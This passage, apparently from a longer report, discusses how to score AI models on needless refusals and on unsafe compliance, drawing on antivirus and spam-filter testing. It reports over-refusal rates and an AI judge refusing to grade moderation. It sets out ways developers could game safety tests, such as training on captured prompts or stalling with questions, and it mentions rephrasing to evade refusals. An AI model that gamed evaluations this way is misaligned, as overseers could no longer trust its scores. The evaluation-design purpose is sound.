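A public score can credit models for answering harmless requests without rewarding unsafe compliance, as long as it also counts the hazardous requests they answer. The tester then has to decide how much each error matters, and that decision can change the order of the models. Suppose four models produce these results:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Hazardous requests answered | Youden's J | Harmless refusals plus ten times hazardous answers |
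|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 68 | 302 |
| B | 6% | 2% | 92 | 26 |
| C | 25% | 1% | 74 | 35 |
| D | 3% | 8% | 89 | 83 |

Higher values of J are better, as are lower values in the last column. Ranking the models only by how few harmless requests they refuse gives A, D, B, C, which puts a model that answers almost a third of hazardous requests first. Ranking by J gives B, D, C, A, and ranking by the weighted total gives B, C, D, A. If the tester excludes every model that answers more than 5% of hazardous requests, only B and C remain.

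D refuses 22 percentage points fewer of the harmless requests than C but answers seven points more of the hazardous ones, so C overtakes D once the weight on hazardous answers exceeds 22/7, or about 3.1. B ranks first at every weight between 0.5 and 19, so people who disagree strongly about the weight could still agree on the best model.

Like J, the weighted total compares error rates, not individual requests. If one request in a thousand is hazardous, a weight of ten makes one unsafe answer count as much as 9,990 needless refusals. A tester who publishes a weight should therefore also say how common they think hazardous requests are.

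### How antivirus and spam-filter testers combine the two errors

Antivirus programs can miss malware or block a harmless file, and testers have long reported both. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) compared 20 consumer products on 10,000 malicious files and a separate set of clean ones. AV-Comparatives, a testing lab, prints the number of false alarms beside each protection rate, because a product that raises many false alarms can reach a high detection rate more easily. It sorts the products into four groups by protection rate, and its awards depend on both errors:

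| False alarms | Group 4 (weakest protection) | Group 3 | Group 2 | Group 1 (strongest protection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Tested | Standard | Advanced | Advanced+ |
| 11–20 | Tested | Tested | Standard | Advanced |
| 21–40 | Tested | Tested | Tested | Standard |
| More than 40 | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |

F-Secure and TotalAV had the highest protection rate, 99.98%, but they raised 19 false alarms each and got the second-highest award. Microsoft Defender stopped slightly less malware (99.93%) but raised three false alarms and got the highest award. Trend Micro raised eight false alarms, but its protection rate of 99.09% was the lowest in the test, and it got the lowest award level. A very good result on either measure can't make up for a poor result on the other. Readers who don't mind false alarms can ignore the awards and compare the protection rates.

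Spam filters get a single number. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam methodology*, the rulebook of a company that tests security products, defines it as:

final score = spam catch rate − 5 × weighted false positive rate

A false positive here is a legitimate email that the filter treats as spam. A filter must score at least 98 points and deliver email reasonably promptly to earn the basic award. Newsletters count for only a fifth as much as other legitimate emails because people disagree about whether they are spam, and spam that some recipients might want is given the same reduced weight. An AI tester could similarly give less weight to dual-use requests.

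The weight of five is Virus Bulletin's own choice. In its *VBSpam comparative review* (2010), the weight was three and the pass mark was 96. In its *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), a filter from Coro caught 99.758% of spam but blocked 0.38% of legitimate emails, and its score of 97.884 fell just short of the pass mark. Under the 2010 formula, it would have scored about 98.6 and passed comfortably. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, acknowledge that customers want different balances between missed spam and blocked legitimate emails, but they still publish one score so that readers can compare products.

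Weighting false positives heavily makes sense for email, where most missed spam is a nuisance but a blocked job offer can be a serious loss. It would be a bad choice for hazardous AI requests. Virus Bulletin's formula would rank the four models D, B, A, C, placing the model that answers 30% of hazardous requests above the one that answers 1%.

These tests show that an outside organisation can regularly report both kinds of error, but they do not show whether doing so has improved the software. Spam is also much easier to collect than real hazardous requests to AI systems. The test that Răileanu and Luca describe used 97,781 spam emails over 16 days. Outside AI testers have no comparable supply of hazardous requests, because usually only the companies see what attackers type.

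### Which requests to send

Testers should report over-refusal and unsafe compliance side by side, because neither rate predicts the other across models. The drawback is that two rates don't produce a single ranking, and journalists may quote only the more striking one. A chart with one rate on each axis would help, since readers could see at once which models do badly on both.

Tests should score contested speech separately from hazardous requests, so that writing political posts can't offset helping with a weapon. Suppose a test has 950 political prompts and 50 hazardous ones, and reports the percentage of all prompts that each model handled correctly. A model that answers all 50 hazardous requests loses only five percentage points, and it can make up that loss by writing 50 more of the political posts.

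Some requests don't fit clearly into either group, such as the Oversight Board's requests for limericks endorsing violence against a leader. A tester can put these in a separate category and report what the models did without calling either response correct.

The harmless and hazardous prompts should also resemble each other. If the hazardous ones are longer and more technical, a model can score well by refusing anything that sounds technical. Matched prompts keep the task the same and change only the source of the risk, as *RefusalBench* did by changing the target protein. But attackers don't write matched prompts, so testers also need to disguise some of their requests and keep trying after a refusal.

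A tester can require a model to refuse nearly everything in a should-refuse set before ranking it. *RefusalBench* puts the minimum refusal rate for any well-aligned model at 95% on such prompts, and 11 of its 19 models fell short. Omitting those models' results would leave readers less informed, so it would be better to list them unranked, with their rates of both unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal.

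Passing this minimum doesn't prove much, because openly harmful prompts are the easiest to catch and a model that refuses everything would pass too. The set also stops being useful for comparison once every model passes. AV-Comparatives now addresses a similar problem by removing some of the malicious files that every product catches, starting with the oldest. An AI tester could do the same with hazardous prompts, but the remaining prompts would be harder, so failure rates would no longer be comparable across years.

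### How to count partial help and fallbacks

Many responses are neither a full answer nor a refusal. According to *RefusalBench*, half of the 18 leading models it analysed often gave hedged, partial help with dual-use tasks, which a simple count of refusals would miss. A tester could record four outcomes and grade each one according to the request:

| Outcome | Harmless request | Hazardous request |
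|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Correct | Unsafe compliance |
| Partial help | Grade how useful it is | Unsafe if it would materially help an attacker |
| Fallback | Grade the weaker model's answer | Grade the weaker model's answer |
| Refusal | Over-refusal | Correct |

Grading the weaker model's answer matters in both columns, because a student who gets a good explanation from a backup model, or an attacker who gets a working exploit from one, has lost little from the switch. Testers should still report how often fallbacks happen, because customers may be paying for the stronger model. Claude Fable 5's two very different scores on the same science exam show how misleading one combined figure can be.

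Recording more outcomes gives judges more to disagree about. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI judges, which disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help, the cases these extra categories are meant to capture.

### Which product to test and who should judge it

A company's models can behave differently in its chatbot than through its API. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini and ChatGPT through both their websites and their APIs. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed 18% of the answers from each website as moderated, compared with 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT through the API. With only 100 prompts, ChatGPT's five-point difference could be due to chance. The judges also disagreed a lot. Claude Haiku agreed with the human annotators only 14% of the time on which of two ChatGPT answers was more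 restricted.

Testing only the API can therefore make a chatbot look more permissive than it is for most users, while testing only the chatbot can understate what an attacker could get through the API. Claude Fable 5.1, tested without its classifiers, gave unsafe answers more than ten times as often through the API as in the app. Testing the chatbot is also slow. Lipphardt and colleagues couldn't automate their queries to the websites and had to enter them by hand, which would be impractical for thousands of prompts.

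The judge shouldn't come from a company in the ranking. Both of SpeechMap's judges have. However, excluding every ranked company may leave only older or weaker models to do the judging. Some models also refuse to act as judges. Gemini, for example, blocked every attempt by Lipphardt and colleagues to have it judge moderation.

An independent judge may still be wrong about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, whose over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99 across models and tests, but whose unsafe-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. One judge found that Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.11% of the toxic prompts in a hate-speech test, and the other put the figure at 1.12%. Testers should use several judges and pay experts to settle disputed answers, at least for biology and cybersecurity.

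### Error margins and private prompts

Suppose the tester measured the four models with 100 hazardous prompts each. Model B answered two, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. Model D answered eight, and its range is roughly 4% to 15%. Both ranges include the 5% ceiling, so this test can't show that B is below it and D is above it. With 500 different prompts and the same 2% result, B's range would narrow to about 1.1% to 3.6%, but running the same 100 prompts five times wouldn't narrow it this way.

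Microsoft's *Why you need large data sets to measure yourself effectively* warns that in a small sample, one false positive by chance can make a good spam filter look very bad. Răileanu and Luca's test has this problem because it included only 1,177 legitimate emails besides newsletters. Blocking one of them by mistake would have lowered the leading filter's score by about 0.42 points and moved it from first place to eighth.

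Ranking models as tied when their scores are within the margin of error would remove some of a company's incentive to release several versions and advertise the one that gained a place through luck. Many neighbouring models would then share a place, which is unpopular with people who want a clear ranking. For a ceiling on unsafe compliance, the safest rule is that the top of the error range, not just the measured rate, must be below it.

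Hazardous prompts should stay private because attackers could get ideas from them and developers could train on them, but this means most outsiders can't check whether the prompts are fair. *RefusalBench* partly addresses this by publishing its selection criteria and a hash of each private prompt. A hash is a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, so a researcher who later gets access can confirm that the prompt is the original. The hash doesn't show whether the prompt is fair, so the tester could also let a few independent experts read the whole set under a confidentiality agreement and publish their objections.

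### Who should set the weight and the ceiling

Setting the weight and the ceiling requires judging risks to the public, and each obvious candidate for the job has a problem. AI companies benefit from lenient standards. Users suffer all the needless refusals but only a small part of the harm from an attack. A volunteer tester may be impartial but has no access to intelligence about what attackers are trying to do.

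*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which FAR.AI published in early 2025, used a 20% ceiling on compliance with dangerous chemistry requests as an illustration and called the figure arbitrary. More usefully, it argues that testers need to know what a model can do as well as how often it complies. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests in its test, but o1 had considerably more knowledge of chemistry. Similar rates of unsafe compliance could therefore carry very different risks. A 5% ceiling might be strict for a model with little knowledge of pathogens but dangerously high for one that could guide someone through making a weapon.

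Government AI institutes seem best placed to set the ceilings. They can ask to test models without safeguards, as FAR.AI recommends, and they can consult people who know about real threats. They should set a separate ceiling for each kind of hazard and each level of capability, and publish their reasons. Readers can then compare the models that pass by choosing how to weight the published error rates, as AV-Comparatives' readers can, and a hospital and a bank may reasonably choose different weights.

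Officials make mistakes too, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 suggests. A government might also set lenient ceilings to help domestic companies. Publishing the raw error rates limits the damage, because critics can recalculate the ranking with a different ceiling.

A ceiling also encourages developers to use the whole allowance. If models that pass compete only on over-refusal, the developer of model B gains by raising its threshold until it answers 4.9% of hazardous requests. In the earlier bell-curve model, this would cut its refusals of harmless requests from 6% to about 2.5%, but more than double its unsafe answers. Penalizing unsafe answers even below the ceiling discourages this. With a weight of ten on unsafe answers, B's total would worsen from 26 to about 51.5.

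### How companies could game a paired score

The company being tested can see even private prompts, because they pass through its servers. It could save them and train its model to refuse them, or add them to a filter. Virus Bulletin gives the makers of spam filters weekly feedback outside the official test periods, including copies of emails their filters misjudged. That is reasonable when new spam arrives every day, but a small set of hazardous prompts would no longer be a useful test after such feedback. A tester should write new hazardous prompts for each round and keep some old ones for comparison. If a model does much better on the old prompts, its developer may have trained on them.

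A company could also offer testers a special version. Virus Bulletin requires makers to enter a publicly available version. An AI tester can go further and buy ordinary accounts without saying who they are for, although a company might still recognise the pattern of requests. The tester should never use a verified account for the main ranking, because its looser safeguards would lower the refusal rate without helping ordinary users. Results for verified customers belong in a separate table.

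Companies might try to choose which results the public sees. In Răileanu and Luca's review, half of the full email security products were in private tests with unpublished results. A company could test its product privately until it does well before entering a public test. Virus Bulletin limits this by generally not letting companies withdraw once an official test has started, and it can add products without being asked. But it also accepts commissions from the companies it tests, which creates a conflict of interest like the one in credit ratings.

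A chatbot could avoid answering without being marked as refusing by asking one clarifying question after another. Email filters can similarly gain an advantage in catching spam by delaying every message, so Virus Bulletin measures how long they hold legitimate ones. Chatbot testers can allow one or two questions and then count the lack of an answer as a failure. Developers might also replace refusals with vague "partial help", so judges need to check whether a harmless user could use it.

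The hardest trick to detect is strengthening only the safeguards that the test covers. If the hazardous prompts are all about biology and cyberattacks, a company could improve those two filters and neglect chemical weapons. Changing the subjects without notice would help, but each new subject needs its own experts, whom a volunteer-run project may not be able to afford.

### Safer answers to risky questions

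Companies can also help more people without simply raising a threshold. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, so rephrasing a dangerous question could get a full answer. Safe-completion training is based on the safety of the answer instead. The model learns to answer fully when there is no material risk, to give general guidance without operational details when the subject is restricted, and otherwise to decline with a reason and a safer alternative.

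One scoring model rates each answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to a dual-use question has helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0, a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview. No amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would get 1, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1.

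To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, and its safe answers were more helpful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious.

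Failures also seem to have become less severe in OpenAI's products. Of the unsafe answers that o3, an earlier model, gave to the biology prompts, 42.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may explain only part of the improvement.

OpenAI changed its rules at the same time, allowing broad overviews of some criminal methods, such as the common tactics of car thieves, that it would previously have refused. Some of the gain in helpfulness may therefore come from forbidding less. But human reviewers who had not seen the rules also favoured the safe-completion version, rating 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the other version. They found its answers more helpful 53% of the time, and the other version's more helpful 30% of the time.

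The graders rated each answer separately, so a remaining worry is that someone could combine several safe overviews into something dangerous. Users may also not know what the model has left out. OpenAI's helpfulness score partly addresses this by rewarding refusals that are open and well explained, unlike the responses Zheng and colleagues studied, in which the model was vague without telling the user.

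### Looser safeguards for verified users

A company can also check who is sending a dual-use request. Anthropic does this through its Life Sciences Verification Program and, for security teams, its Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The earlier cost formula shows why this can work so well. Suppose one public request in a thousand is hazardous, the safeguard has d = 2, and its best threshold is 1. If vetting reduces hazardous requests to one in 100,000, the best threshold for verified users rises to about 3.3. These are the results for a million requests from each group:

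| | Public users | Verified users |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | About 158,500 | About 480 |
| Hazardous requests sent | 1,000 | 10 |
| Hazardous requests answered | About 159 | About 9 |

Verified users get almost no needless refusals, and the public threshold doesn't change. But the safeguard now lets through about 90% of the hazardous requests that verified users send, so nearly all the protection comes from the vetting. A stolen account or a dishonest employee would be very valuable to an attacker. The company therefore still needs to watch for misuse and should keep blocking the most dangerous requests for everyone.

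Verification is also unfair to people who do legitimate work but can't easily prove it, such as independent researchers, students and staff at small laboratories in poorer countries. Lipphardt and colleagues similarly object that looser moderation on APIs favours people with technical skills and money.

Verified access could make the public product worse. If half of the harmless biology requests move to the verified programme, the ratio of hazardous to harmless requests in the public product doubles. The best public threshold in the example then falls from 1 to about 0.65, and the safeguard refuses 25.7% of the remaining harmless requests instead of 15.9%. The company would also hear fewer complaints, because the professionals most able to complain would have left. Testers should therefore keep measuring over-refusal in the public product after a verified programme opens.

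Vetting also raises privacy objections, because a company has to learn who people are and where they work, and it may want to know what they are working on. A biotech firm might not want an AI company to know which drug it is developing, and a security team might not want to disclose its client's weaknesses. Anthropic's customers had already complained about data retention, and Anthropic listed this among the complaints that Fable 5.1 was meant to address. A university or professional body could confirm that someone is qualified without passing on their research plans. That would reduce what the AI company learns during vetting, but the company would still need to monitor some conversations to catch a verified user who turns out to be dangerous.
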